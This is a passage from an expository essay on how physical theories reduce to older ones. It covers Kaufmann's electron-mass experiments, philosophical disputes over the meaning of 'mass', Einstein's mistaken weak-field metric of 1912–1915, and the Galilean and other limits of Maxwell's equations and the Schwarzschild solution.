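Walter Kaufmann carried out the main experiments between 1901 and 1906. According to Potters, he placed a piece of radium bromide in an evacuated flask and let its fast electrons, known as β-rays, pass through a diaphragm to a photographic plate. With no field, the electrons made a dot. A magnetic field spread the dot into a straight line because the electrons had different speeds, and adding an electric field turned the line into a curve. Each point on the curve shows the magnetic and electric deflections of electrons with one speed.

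Kaufmann had to infer the mass from the deflections recorded on the plate. If M is the transverse mass in Planck's sense, a magnetic field bends the path by an amount proportional to e/(Mv), and an electric field by one proportional to e/(Mv²). Dividing the first by the second gives the speed v. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives e/M. Physicists took electrodynamics to imply that the charge e is the same at all speeds, so any change in e/M had to be a change in M.

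Kaufmann's first plates showed that the electron's mass depends on its speed, but he compared this result with the wrong quantity. He had used G. F. C. Searle's model of the electron, and Abraham objected in 1902 that Kaufmann's derivation justified a conclusion only about the longitudinal mass. Kaufmann's fields pushed the electrons sideways, so his experiment tested the transverse mass. Kaufmann then reanalysed his data using Abraham's model and took new plates. These agreed with the model so closely that Kaufmann declared the electron's mass to be purely electromagnetic, meaning that it comes entirely from the electron's own field.

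After Lorentz published his formulas, Kaufmann ran a more accurate series of experiments to decide between the theories. He announced the result in November 1905 and published the details in 1906. He compared the theories with the data in three ways, using the constants of the curve, the charge-to-mass ratio and the size of the deflection. The Lorentz–Einstein formula fitted the data worst each time. Abraham's and Bucherer's theories fitted better, but the data did not distinguish between them. Kaufmann concluded that the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed.

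Confusion about definitions does not explain this verdict. Kaufmann had noticed that Einstein's transverse mass differed from Lorentz's and had corrected for the difference. Relativity's predictions also fit the measured deflections less well than a rival theory's.

### Planck's reanalysis and Bucherer's measurements

Planck reanalyzed Kaufmann's data in September 1906. He calculated the electrons' speed and momentum from the deflections without using any model, then compared them with the predictions of Abraham's theory and relativity. The results were still closer to Abraham's predictions, but they also implied that some electrons were moving faster than light, which neither theory allowed. A different formula for mass could not remove this result, because the speed comes from the ratio of the two deflections and the two field strengths. Planck therefore argued that the smaller deviations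 were no reason to prefer Abraham's theory. His reanalysis did not vindicate relativity, but it gave physicists a reason to doubt the measurements whichever theory they preferred.

In his 1907 review, Einstein derived the electric and magnetic deflections directly from the equations of motion, without using a longitudinal or transverse mass, and plotted relativity's predictions beside Kaufmann's experimental curve. The agreement looked tolerable, but the differences were systematic and larger than Kaufmann's margin of error. Einstein wanted more varied observations before deciding whether the experiment or the theory was at fault. He also thought the rival theories improbable because they rested on arbitrary assumptions about the shape of a moving electron.

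Bucherer's own experiments changed the picture in 1908. Bucherer's letter to Einstein of 7 September lists measurements at five speeds. For each one he used a theory's formula for mass to calculate e/m, the charge-to-mass ratio the electron would have at rest. The correct formula should give the same ratio every time. In units of 10⁷ electromagnetic units per gram, he found:

| v/c | e/m by "Maxwell's original theory" | e/m by relativity |
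|---|---|---|
| 0.3178 | 1.676 | 1.695 |
| 0.3792 | 1.678 | 1.706 |
| 0.4286 | 1.670 | 1.706 |
| 0.5160 | 1.648 | 1.704 |
| 0.6879 | 1.578 | 1.705 |

Bucherer evidently meant the rigid electron by "Maxwell's original theory", because Abraham's formula reproduces the middle column from the last one to within half a per cent. The middle column falls by about 6%, while the last four figures for relativity stay within about 0.1% of one another. Bucherer blamed the lower first figure on a 62-hour exposure, during which it was hard to keep the magnet's current steady. His own constant-volume model would have done even worse than Abraham's, since the same conversion makes e/m fall from about 1.66 at the second speed to 1.53 at the last.

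The test is well designed because both columns come from the same measurements, and the quantity that should stay constant has a fixed meaning in both theories. The result also contradicted Bucherer's expectations. In another letter that week, Bucherer (1908) told Einstein that he had still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began, and called his new proof "absolutely irrefutable".

Adolf Bestelmeyer and other physicists challenged the experiment, and almost a decade passed before there were generally accepted data, which supported relativity. Michel Janssen suspects that theoretical considerations eventually won acceptance for the formula and that physicists paid lip service to the experiments when these suited them. Potters replies that experimental factors were also important. Planck recalculated Kaufmann's results and conceded that they were unfavourable, which is hard to square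 with mere lip service. But he did not give up relativity because of them.

### Kuhn and Feyerabend on the word "mass"

Half a century later, philosophers including Thomas Kuhn used mass to argue that Newton's mechanics is not a limiting case of relativity. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn wrote that restricting relativity to low speeds gives equations that look like Newton's, but their symbols still stand for relativistic position, time and mass. Newtonian mass is conserved, while relativistic mass can be converted into energy. He argued that the equations become Newton's laws only if we give the symbols Newtonian meanings, and then they are no longer the equations we derived from relativity.

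Paul Feyerabend argued similarly in the 1960s. In his view, classical mass is a property of a body, whereas relativistic mass is a relation between a body and a frame of reference, so equal numerical values do not show that the concepts are the same. This describes γm well, since γ depends on the observer, but not the rest mass m, which is the same in every frame. His contrast therefore depends on matching classical mass with γm rather than m.

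Hartry Field, in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), proposed that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both m and γm. On his account, a Newtonian statement is true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. "Mass is the same for all observers" holds only for m, and "momentum is mass times velocity" holds only for γm, so neither statement has a definite truth value. A statement such as "a body with more mass needs more force to produce the same change of velocity" can be true for both.

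John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) that Newton's "mass" refers to rest mass. Part of their case is that the statement about momentum supports γm only if "velocity" means distance divided by laboratory time. If we divide instead by the time shown on a clock moving with the body, the velocity is γv and momentum is m times that, so the mass is m at every speed. Janssen and Mecklenburg write relativistic momentum in this form. This is a natural way to write relativity, but it keeps "mass" matched to m by changing what "velocity" is matched to, and a Newtonian who measured speeds with laboratory clocks would not have been using that velocity.

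Held-out laws do not settle the choice between m and γm either. Newton's law that mass is the same for all observers favours m, but the conservation of mass favours γm, because the total of γm is conserved in every collision, while the total of m changes when bodies stick together and warm up. We would expect Field's indeterminacy if only slow bodies had ever been available for comparison. Einstein's definitions of 1905 add two more quantities, γ²m and γ³m, that nobody could have distinguished from Newton's mass by measuring slow bodies.

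In 1970 Nagel answered Feyerabend by denying that a theory fixes the whole meaning of every term in it. He argued that many terms have established uses in experimental work that do not depend on the theories under test. Without such terms, two theories could not predict conflicting results for the same experiment. The electron experiments support him. Abraham and Planck disagreed about why an electron has mass, but they could read the same photographic plate and agree on which theory's predictions fit it better.

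Kuhn's claim doesn't change the arithmetic of a limit check. At a tenth of the speed of light, relativity predicts a sideways deflection 0.5% smaller than Newtonian mechanics does, whatever anyone means by "mass", and the difference shrinks as (v/c)². But his claim does require a defence of matching one theory's "mass" to the other's. Whoever runs the check has to say whether Newton's mass stands for m or γm and keep to that choice. A successful check then applies only to the laws that were compared.

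Low speed alone does not recover Newton's law that masses add up. A helium nucleus at rest has about 0.75% less rest mass than the two protons and two neutrons that form it. For the law to hold, the energy that binds the parts must also be small compared with their mc². When carbon burns, the energy released is equivalent to about one ten-billionth of the mass, a loss too small for a chemist's balance to detect.

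## Einstein's rejection of nearly correct gravitational equations, 1912 to 1915

Einstein's unusual definition of force in 1905 did no harm, because his definition of mass compensated for it. In 1912 he made a more harmful choice when he matched quantities in a new theory to Newton's gravitational field. One match was wrong, which made good equations appear not to reduce to Newton's theory in the appropriate limit. This was one reason he set aside, for almost three years, equations very close to those of general relativity, his theory of gravity.

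### The metric and Newton's potential

A metric is a rule for turning differences in coordinates into distances. On a flat sheet with a square grid, Pythagoras's theorem supplies the rule, ds² = dx² + dy². On a globe marked with latitude and longitude, the rule needs a coefficient that varies from place to place, because a degree of longitude covers 111 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60° north. Special relativity has a similar rule for events in space and time:

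ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

Here ds/c is the time that passes on a clock moving steadily from one event to the other. By August 1912, Einstein was convinced that gravity consists of variations in the coefficients of this rule. In general there are ten coefficients, written g₁₁, g₁₂ and so on up to g₄₄. The indices 1 to 3 stand for the directions of space and 4 for time, so g₄₄ is the coefficient of dt².

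Newton's theory needs only one number at each place, the gravitational potential φ. At a distance r from a body of mass M it equals −GM/r, where G is Newton's constant, and a falling body accelerates in the direction in which φ decreases fastest. Before Einstein could check whether a set of equations gave back Newton's law, he had to say what the ten coefficients look like in a weak, static field, meaning one that doesn't change with time. His answer is already on the first page of the Zurich notebook, the research notes he kept from the summer of 1912 to the spring of 1913, as Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, points out. He expected the form

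ds² = c²(x, y, z)dt² − dx² − dy² − dz².

Only g₄₄ varies, and it corresponds to Newton's potential. The other coefficients keep their values from special relativity, so space is flat.

Einstein had good reasons to expect this. He relied on the equivalence principle, which says that uniform acceleration has the same effects as a uniform gravitational field. If we rewrite the metric of special relativity for an observer who accelerates steadily in the x direction, c becomes c₀ + ax, where c₀ and a are constants, and the coefficients of dx², dy² and dz² stay at −1. According to Norton (2005), in *What Was Einstein's "Fateful Prejudice"?*, Einstein then mistakenly assumed that space is flat in all static fields, as it is in this special one. In an earlier paper on static fields, written in Prague, he had assumed flat space but warned that the assumption might prove wrong, and noted that it fails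 on a rotating disk. Straumann wonders why Einstein didn't remember this.

### Why the Ricci tensor seemed to fail

The mathematician Marcel Grossmann, a friend from Einstein's student days, introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces. The natural starting point for his gravitational equations was the Ricci tensor, a set of ten expressions formed from the metric and its first and second derivatives. Equations built on it can hold in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance. Einstein wanted general covariance because he hoped to extend the principle of relativity to accelerated motion.

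In Poisson's equation, which expresses Newton's law of gravity, the second derivatives of the gravitational potential φ in the three directions of space add up to a quantity proportional to the density of matter. The Ricci tensor has four groups of second derivatives, and only one of them resembles this sum. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *Research Notes on Relativity*, Einstein wrote in the notebook that the other three ought to vanish in a weak field. He found that they do in coordinates that satisfy what physicists now call the harmonic condition. This restriction was legitimate because Newton's equation also holds only in certain coordinates.

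Einstein's next difficulty was real, and it arose when he set the Ricci tensor proportional to the energy-momentum tensor, which lists the density and flow of energy and momentum in matter. In a weak field, the conservation of energy and momentum and the harmonic condition together force the trace of the energy-momentum tensor, a sum over its diagonal components, to be the same everywhere. For a cloud of dust the trace is the density, so, as Straumann notes, these equations could not even describe a star surrounded by empty space.

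Einstein repaired the fault by adding a term that contains the trace. The repaired equations satisfy the conservation laws, and they are the weak-field equations of general relativity as physicists use it today. But they conflict with flat space, as a body at rest with density ρ shows. Choose units in which c = 1, so that g₄₄ is +1 and g₁₁ is −1 where there is no gravity. Each coefficient departs from these values by an amount that obeys its own version of Poisson's equation, with these sources:

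| Coefficient | Source without the trace term | Source with the trace term |
|---|---|---|
| g₄₄ | ρ | ρ − ½ρ = ½ρ |
| g₁₁, g₂₂, g₃₃ | 0 | 0 + ½ρ = ½ρ |

Without the trace term, matter at rest changes only g₄₄. With it, the spatial coefficients change by exactly as much as g₄₄ does.

If space is flat and g₄₄ is the only coefficient that varies, the harmonic condition for a static field requires g₄₄ to have the same value everywhere. Newton's potential is then constant too, which would mean that objects don't fall.

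A different choice of coordinates would not have made the flat form work. In the empty space around a body, setting its Ricci tensor to zero requires every second derivative of c to vanish, including mixed ones such as ∂²c/∂x∂y. Newton's law requires only that the three unmixed ones add up to zero. Near the Sun, c should be about c₀ − GM/(c₀r). In units of GM/(c₀r³), its second derivatives are −2 along the radius and +1 in each of the two directions across it. These add up to zero, as Newton's law requires, but none of them is zero. Only linear functions such as c₀ + ax have second derivatives that all vanish, so the flat form and the Ricci tensor agree only in a uniform field, the case from which Einstein had taken the flat form.

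In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published their theory in a paper known by the first word of its German title, *Entwurf* ("outline"). Grossmann reported there that the Ricci tensor does not reduce to Newton's expression "in the special case of an infinitely weak, static gravitational field". The paper gave no details and did not mention the choice of coordinates. Norton recalls that this omission led some early historians to suppose that Einstein didn't know he was free to choose them. Einstein had assumed that space is flat in a weak, static field before he ran the check, so he had not adjusted the match between the theory's variables and Newtonian quantities to suit the result. But fixing that match early also made the mistake in it harder to find.

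### How the Entwurf theory supported the wrong entry

Einstein built the Entwurf equations from the physical requirements that they conserve energy and momentum and reduce to Poisson's equation in a weak static field. The equations lack general covariance and have no trace term, so a body at rest changes only g₄₄, and space stays flat in the first approximation. Einstein could recover the Newtonian limit without changing how he matched the theory's variables to known quantities.

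In June 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the Entwurf theory on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, advances by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe the surviving calculations. Einstein first got 1,821 arcseconds, because he had used a mass for the Sun ten times too large and the mass enters the formula squared. The correct result for the theory is 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about this figure and kept working on the theory. Janssen and Renn think that was reasonable, since a theory that explains less than half of an anomaly is disappointing but not refuted.

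Einstein also used the theory to defend the way he had matched its variables to known quantities. In March 1915 he sent the astronomer Erwin Freundlich what he called a proof that the planets could not feel a field in g₁₁. He showed from the conservation laws that T₁₁, the component of the energy-momentum tensor that describes pressure in the x direction, adds up to zero over the whole of a static body. If T₁₁ is the only source of g₁₁, the main part of the g₁₁ field therefore vanishes far from the Sun. T₁₁ is the only source in the Entwurf equations because they have no trace term, but Einstein had designed those equations to produce the flat form he was defending. With a trace term, the Sun's density is also a source, and it adds up to the Sun's mass, so the main part of the field does not vanish.

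### The correct weak-field metric

In general relativity, the metric of a weak static field, which Straumann writes in units with c = 1, is

ds² = (1 + 2φ/c²)c²dt² − (1 − 2φ/c²)(dx² + dy² + dz²),

where c is now a constant, the speed of light far from any mass. At the Sun's surface φ/c² is about −2.1 millionths, so each coefficient differs from its value in special relativity by about 4 parts in a million.

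A slow body hardly responds to the change in the spatial coefficients. In a time dt, a body with speed v covers a distance v dt, so we can replace dx² + dy² + dz² by v²dt². Taking the square root and keeping the largest terms gives

ds = c dt × [1 + φ/c² − ½v²/c² + …].

Multiplying ds/dt by −mc gives −mc² + ½mv² − mφ. Apart from the constant mc², this is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and Newton's laws of motion follow from that difference. The altered spatial coefficients first appear in the next group of terms, as φv²/c⁴. This is smaller than φ/c² by a factor of v²/c², which is one part in a hundred million for the Earth in its orbit. The small change in g₄₄ matters more because it multiplies c²dt², the square of the distance light would travel in the time dt.

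Newton's law follows whether space is flat or slightly curved, because the motion of slow bodies determines g₄₄ but not the spatial coefficients, which have to be matched to something else. Einstein had therefore asked for more than the limit check requires.

Measurements of light can show which entry is correct, because for light v²/c² is 1 and the two changes count equally. Setting ds to zero gives the speed of light in these coordinates, which is c(1 + φ/c²) if only g₄₄ varies and c(1 + 2φ/c²) if the spatial coefficients vary too. With the correct entry, light passing the Sun is therefore slowed twice as much, and its path bends twice as far. For a ray that grazes the Sun's edge, the deflection angle is 2GM/(c²R) with the old entry and 4GM/(c²R) with the correct one, where R is the Sun's radius.

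| Quantity | Only g₄₄ varies | Spatial coefficients vary too |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of slow bodies | Newton's | Newton's |
| Redshift of light leaving the Sun | 2.1 parts in a million | 2.1 parts in a million |
| Bending of light at the Sun's edge | 0.87 arcseconds | 1.75 arcseconds |
| Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, per century | 18 arcseconds (Entwurf theory) | 43 arcseconds |

Einstein gave the two angles as 0.85 and 1.7. The redshift depends only on g₄₄, so it can't distinguish the entries. Mercury's motion can, even though the planet moves slowly, because the unexplained part of that motion is an effect of the next order. In the coordinates used here, the change in the spatial coefficients adds about 29 arcseconds to the Entwurf theory's 18, and a difference in the second-order part of g₄₄ subtracts about 4.

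Einstein had urged astronomers to measure the bending of light during the 1914 eclipse, visible from the Crimea. A good measurement could have exposed the wrong entry a year before he found it, but the outbreak of war prevented Freundlich's expedition from observing the eclipse. The 1919 eclipse expeditions reported results favouring the larger angle.

### The historians' dispute

Historians agree that Einstein expected space to be flat in a static field, but they disagree about how far this expectation explains his rejection of the Ricci tensor.

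The Einstein Papers Project calls the flat form the "culprit" and holds that it made the failure inevitable. The order of the notes supports this reading. Three pages after finding the repaired weak-field equations, Einstein carefully set out an argument for the flat form, and neither those equations nor the harmonic condition appears after that page. Norton gives much the same account. So does John Stachel, according to *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019), which adds that, in Stachel's version, Einstein expected the Ricci tensor to reduce first to his own static theory of 1912 and only then to Newton's theory.

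Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, seriously doubt that Einstein noticed the conflict between the flat form and the harmonic condition. They emphasize energy conservation and his use of coordinates. A physicist today writes down equations that hold in all coordinates and chooses convenient coordinates only to compare the theory with Newton's. (The choice can matter, since some solutions have different limits in different coordinates.) In the notebook, Einstein instead struck out the unwanted terms and treated what was left as the fundamental equations. Any condition he imposed to recover Newton's law therefore restricted the whole theory. The condition also had to be compatible with the conservation of energy and momentum and leave enough freedom for accelerated observers. On this account, he found no condition that met all three demands.

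Scholars also disagree about why Einstein used coordinates in this way. Most of the group that studied the notebook together, including Janssen and Renn, think he did not yet have the modern understanding. Norton, in the minority, thinks he did, but conjectures that he mistakenly treated coordinate systems as physically real. Einstein certainly made that mistake later in 1913, when he argued that no generally covariant equations could be acceptable. If the coordinates in which Newton's law reappears were physically real, a theory that depended on them would gain nothing from equations that also held in other coordinates. Norton admits that the evidence does not decide the question, and Janssen and Renn consider their account compatible with either view.

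The next proposal in the notebook is the strongest evidence that flat space alone does not explain Einstein's rejections. He split the Ricci tensor in two and kept a part that historians call the November tensor. It reduces to Newton's expression under a different coordinate condition, which the flat form satisfies, but he still dropped it. Norton, following a suggestion of Renn's, thinks that Einstein could not extract the energy of the gravitational field from this tensor because he multiplied out compact expressions called Christoffel symbols and was left with too many terms. *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* cites work by Renn and Tilman Sauer for the view that Einstein only seems to have come very close to the final theory in 1912, and still had conceptual difficulties to overcome.

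Einstein's recollections support both sides. His letter to Arnold Sommerfeld of 28 November 1915 mentions only Newton's law. He wrote that he had considered the final equations, without the trace term, with Grossmann three years earlier and had wrongly concluded that they did not give Newton's approximation. But in December he told Besso that he and Grossmann had believed the conservation laws failed too. On New Year's Day 1916 he wrote to Hendrik Lorentz that he had been unable to prove those laws or to see Newton's theory in the equations, and had "even believed to have understood the contrary".

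The two obstacles were probably more closely connected than the dispute suggests. Janssen and Renn accept that the flat form ruled out the trace term, which reconciles the harmonic condition with the conservation laws in a weak field. Without the flat form, Einstein could have kept the repaired equations, and both objections would have disappeared in the weak-field approximation. He would still have had to find the full equations for strong fields, where his difficulties with coordinates and gravitational energy remained.

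### November 1915

By the autumn of 1915, Einstein had lost confidence in the Entwurf theory for other reasons. Its equations did not allow him to treat the forces in a rotating frame as gravity, and his argument that they were the only possible equations had failed. On 4 November he published a paper returning to the November tensor. He could do this without giving up flat space, because the flat form satisfies the coordinate condition used with that tensor.

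Einstein gave up the assumption that the spatial coefficients stay constant in the paper on Mercury that he presented on 18 November. He now required the determinant of the metric, which for a diagonal metric is the product of the four diagonal coefficients, to equal −1. If g₄₄ falls to 1 − α/r, where α is a constant proportional to the Sun's mass, the spatial coefficients have to change to compensate. In Einstein's solution, the coefficient for distances along the radius becomes −(1 + α/r), and the other two stay at −1. This looks different from the metric given above, but it describes the same curved space in other coordinates. He noted that the spatial coefficients now differed from their old values in the first approximation, and said that this would not conflict with Newton's law. He then put the solution into the equation of motion for a slow planet, where only the part that comes from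 g₄₄ remains, and obtained Newton's equations. The next approximation gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds.

Janssen and Renn conclude that these calculations freed Einstein from his prejudice about static fields. A week later, on 25 November, he published the final equations, which include the trace term. In December he told Besso that the strangest result was that Newton's theory of the field is already wrong in the first approximation. He explained that Newton's theory is simple because g₁₁, g₂₂ and g₃₃ do not appear in the equations of motion at that order.

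## Maxwell's equations and the Schwarzschild solution, which have more than one limit

Einstein's difficulty with the Newtonian limit came from matching his theory's variables to Newtonian quantities incorrectly. In other cases the matching is undisputed, and the result depends on how the limit is taken. Maxwell's equations have two low-speed limits, one that suits capacitors and one that suits motors and transformers. The Schwarzschild solution, which describes the empty spacetime around a single mass in general relativity, has at least five limits as the mass goes to infinity.

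### The electric and magnetic limits

Maxwell's equations relate the electric field E and the magnetic field B to the density of charge ρ and the density of current J. In SI units they are:

- ∇·E = ρ/ε₀ (Gauss's law)
- ∇·B = 0
- ∇×E = −∂B/∂t (Faraday's law)
- ∇×B = μ₀J + (1/c²)∂E/∂t (the Ampère–Maxwell law)

The symbol ∇· measures how strongly a field spreads out from a point, and ∇× measures how strongly it circulates around the point. The constants ε₀ and μ₀ set the strength of electric and magnetic forces, and their product is 1/c². Faraday's law says that a changing magnetic field produces a circulating electric field. The last term of the Ampère–Maxwell law, called the displacement current, means that a changing electric field produces a circulating magnetic field.

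Physicists long treated these equations as incompatible with Galilean physics, in which observers in uniform relative motion share a common time and find the same laws. Rousseaux (2013), in *Forty years of Galilean Electromagnetism (1973–2013)*, recounts how Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond and Michel Le Bellac questioned this in 1973. If Einstein's mechanics has a Galilean limit, they asked, why shouldn't electromagnetism have one? They found two:

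| | Electric limit | Magnetic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | E much larger than cB | E much smaller than cB |
| Term that drops out | ∂B/∂t in Faraday's law | Displacement current in the Ampère–Maxwell law |
| Fields for an observer moving at velocity v | E′ = E, B′ = B − v×E/c² | E′ = E + v×B, B′ = B |
| Charge and current for that observer | ρ′ = ρ, J′ = J − ρv | ρ′ = ρ − v·J/c², J′ = J |
| Typical devices | Capacitors | Motors, generators, transformers |

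Low speed alone does not determine whether the electric or the magnetic limit applies. A capacitor with round plates 10 centimetres across and a long coil of the same width, both running at the 50 hertz mains frequency, have the same typical length and time, so their typical speed, length divided by time, is the same small fraction of c. Yet E is about 38 million times cB at the rim of the capacitor's gap, while just inside the coil's windings cB is about 38 million times the circulating electric field.

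The electric limit cannot describe a transformer, because ∇×E is zero in that limit. The electric field then cannot drive a current round a closed loop, so the transformer would have no output. The magnetic limit cannot describe a charging capacitor. In that limit ∇×B equals μ₀J, and since the divergence of a curl is always zero, ∇·J must be zero too. As much current then leaves every point as arrives there, so no charge could build up on the capacitor's plates.

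Moving bodies show the same contrast. When the wire of a generator crosses a magnetic field of 1 tesla at 10 metres per second, an observer moving with the wire finds an electric field of 10 volts per metre in the magnetic limit and none in the electric limit. The magnetic limit fails for a moving charged body. In the 1870s Henry Rowland spun a charged disc and detected a magnetic field. The electric limit accounts for this because a moving charge is a current in that limit (J′ = J − ρv), but not in the magnetic limit. Rousseaux includes Rowland's experiment among several that physicists had explained by special relativity and that the low-speed equations also explain.

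The rule for charge in the magnetic limit looks odd for a Galilean theory. A current-carrying wire that is neutral for one observer has charge density −v·J/c² for another moving at velocity v relative to the first. This imbalance is behind Rosaler's two-wire example, and it remains in the magnetic limit even though every other relativistic effect on the current is removed.

*On the electrodynamics of moving bodies at low velocities*, by de Montigny and Rousseaux, points out that engineers already used both approximations, under the names electroquasistatics and magnetoquasistatics, and that both appear in Maxwell's *Treatise*. The first volume uses the electric limit for insulators. The second uses the magnetic limit for conductors until, near the end, Maxwell adds the displacement current to show that light is an electromagnetic wave.

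### Both limits from the dimensionless equations

Le Bellac and Lévy-Leblond wrote down their two sets of equations and then checked that they obeyed Galilean rules. Manfredi (2013), in *Non-relativistic limits of Maxwell's equations*, derived both sets from the full equations. He measured every quantity in units typical of the system: a length L, a time T, a speed V = L/T, a charge density, and an electric field equal to c times the typical magnetic field. The equations then contain only pure numbers:

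- ∇·E = ρ/α
- ∇·B = 0
- ∇×E = −β ∂B/∂t
- ∇×B = (β/α)J + β ∂E/∂t

Here β is V/c, and α is the typical electric field divided by the field that the typical charge density would produce over the length L if no opposite charge cancelled it. When α is small, positive and negative charges therefore almost cancel. In an ionised gas, α is (λ/L)², where λ is the Debye length, the distance over which a charge imbalance can persist.

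To find the electric limit, let β go to zero while α stays fixed. Write E as E₀ + βE₁ + …, write B in the same way, and collect terms of the same size. With β at zero, Gauss's law gives an ordinary electrostatic field E₀. B₀ neither spreads nor circulates, so it is zero everywhere if it vanishes far away. The terms proportional to β give

∇×B₁ = J/α + ∂E₀/∂t.

The magnetic field is smaller than the electric field by a factor of β, and the displacement current is comparable to the ordinary current. The time-derivative term in Faraday's law is β times the rate of change of the magnetic field, which is itself proportional to β, so the term is of order β² and drops out.

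Manfredi's derivation obtains the magnetic limit by letting α and β go to zero together, with β/α fixed. If the ratio is 1, the largest terms give ∇×B₀ = J, and the next give ∇×E₁ = −∂B₀/∂t. The electric field is now weaker than the magnetic field, and the displacement current is of order β². Gauss's law becomes ∇·E = ρ/β, so the magnetic limit is nearly neutral, with an electric field of order β requiring a charge density of order β².

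The small parameter is V/c in both cases, and only the quantity held fixed differs. Manfredi also tried a path on which β shrinks as the square of α. Every time derivative then drops out, leaving ∇·E₀ = ρ₁ and ∇×B₁ = J, where ρ₁ is the charge density divided by α. Only the equation for the electric field keeps its form for a moving observer. The model is still usable because the magnetic force is negligible on this path, but Manfredi doesn't count it as a full Galilean limit and concludes that there are only two non-trivial ones.

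Mechanics has one Galilean limit because the distances x that matter for slow bodies are much shorter than ct. Over distances much longer than ct, the vx/c² term from Rosaler's Andromeda example can't be neglected, and the transformation becomes x′ = x and t′ = t − vx/c². Lévy-Leblond named this transformation after Lewis Carroll and set it aside because it doesn't allow one event to cause another at a distance. Rousseaux notes that no such argument applies to currents. J can be much larger than cρ, as it is in any neutral wire, or much smaller.

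An engineer can often tell which limit applies before calculating any fields. De Montigny and Rousseaux describe a comparison, developed by James Melcher, of three times for a body of size L and conductivity σ. An imbalance of charge disperses in a time ε₀/σ, a magnetic field diffuses into the body in μ₀σL², and light crosses it in L/c, which always lies between the other two. In a centimetre of copper, charge disperses in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and a magnetic field takes about 7 milliseconds to diffuse in, so the magnetic limit applies. In a centimetre of oil with a conductivity of 10⁻¹² siemens per metre, charge takes about 9 seconds to disperse and a magnetic field diffuses in almost at once, so the electric limit applies. This comparison is not enough for metal parts separated by gaps, such as the plates of a capacitor, which may also be copper. For these, it helps to ask which field remains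 under a steady supply. A battery maintains an electric field in a capacitor and a magnetic field in a coil.

### Mixed limits and c → ∞

A tempting shortcut is to set γ to 1 in relativity's rules for the fields. This gives

E′ = E + v×B and B′ = B − v×E/c²,

which takes one rule from each limit. De Montigny and Rousseaux object that two such changes of observer in succession do not amount to a third of the same form. Suppose we calculate the fields for a moving observer and then use the same rules to return to the original one. An electric field at right angles to the motion comes back multiplied by 1 − v²/c². The loss is tiny at low speed, but it means that the field an observer is supposed to find depends on the route of the calculation. In either of the proper limits, the fields come back unchanged.

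Keeping both time derivatives in the equations for a slow system is also inconsistent. If the displacement current is the main source of B, then B is about VE/c². If E comes mainly from the changing magnetic field, then by Faraday's law E is about VB. Combining these gives E of about (V²/c²)E, which is possible only when V is close to c.

Letting c go to infinity is no safer, because c appears in different places in different systems of units. In Gaussian units, for instance, a factor of 1/c multiplies ∂B/∂t, J and ∂E/∂t. The outcome depends on what stays fixed:

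| Fixed as c → ∞ | Faraday's law | Ampère–Maxwell law |
|---|---|---|
| μ₀, in SI units | ∇×E = −∂B/∂t | ∇×B = μ₀J |
| ε₀, in SI units | ∇×E = −∂B/∂t | ∇×B = 0 |
| Fields and sources in Gaussian units | ∇×E = 0 | ∇×B = 0 |
| Constants of the static force laws | ∇×E = 0 | Unchanged |

Holding μ₀ fixed as c → ∞ gives the magnetic limit, but ρ/ε₀ then grows without bound unless the charge density ρ shrinks as 1/c². In Gaussian units, the same limit implies that currents produce no magnetic field, yet Hans Christian Ørsted saw a current deflect a compass needle in 1820.

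Le Bellac and Lévy-Leblond blamed the units, writing that a system with c in its definitions was "bound to give inconsistent results". Heras (2010), in *The Galilean limits of Maxwell's equations*, traces the problem to two quantities that share the letter c. One comes from comparing the force between charges at rest with the force between steady currents, an experiment that involves no waves. The other is the speed of electromagnetic waves. Heras compares their equal values to the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which is a fact about nature and not a matter of definition. When he writes the equations in a form that covers all the usual unit systems, both the electric and the magnetic limit follow even in Gaussian units.

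Keeping the two apart also produces the last row of the table. The static constants and the conservation of charge together determine the displacement current, so the wave speed appears only in Faraday's law. If the wave speed goes to infinity while the static constants stay fixed, Faraday's term disappears and fields act instantly at any distance. Heras calls this the instantaneous limit. It has the same equations as the electric limit but does not restrict speeds or the strength of the magnetic field, which is why he counts three limits where Manfredi counts two. Rousseaux rejects any limit of this kind because the speed of light is finite, much as Rosaler objects to varying Planck's constant.

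A more serious difficulty is that the instantaneous limit gives contradictory predictions for a coil moving towards a magnet at rest. In the magnet's frame, the charges in the wire cross a magnetic field, and the usual force law, q(E + u×B) for a charge q with velocity u, predicts a current. In the coil's frame, the charges are at rest, so only an electric field could push them. But in the instantaneous limit the electric field in that frame, E′, equals E, which is zero, so there is no current. Heras himself finds that this force law agrees only with the magnetic limit. The conflict is negligible in the electric limit, where magnetic forces are smaller than electric ones by a factor of about v²/c². In the instantaneous limit, B can be arbitrarily strong, so the conflict can be arbitrarily large.

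### The Schwarzschild solution for an infinite mass

In Maxwell's case, two dimensionless numbers were enough to separate the limits. In general relativity it is harder to say what stays fixed, because the places and times at which we would compare two spacetimes belong to the spacetimes themselves. In units where c = 1, the Schwarzschild metric is

ds² = (1 − 2m/r)dt² − dr²/(1 − 2m/r) − r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²).

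Here r labels distance from the centre, θ and φ are angles, and m is GM/c², the mass expressed as a length. For the Sun, m is about 1.5 kilometres. If all the mass lies inside r = 2m, that surface is the horizon of a black hole.

If m goes to infinity while the coordinates stay fixed, the coefficient of dt² goes to minus infinity and that of dr² goes to zero, so the metric has no usable limit. Robert Geroch showed in 1969 that other coordinates give two quite different limits. Paiva, Rebouças and MacCallum list his substitutions in *On limits of spacetimes*. They are easiest to follow with λ = m^(−1/3), so that m goes to infinity as λ goes to zero.

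For one result, set r̃ = λr, t̃ = t/λ and u = θ/λ. The metric becomes

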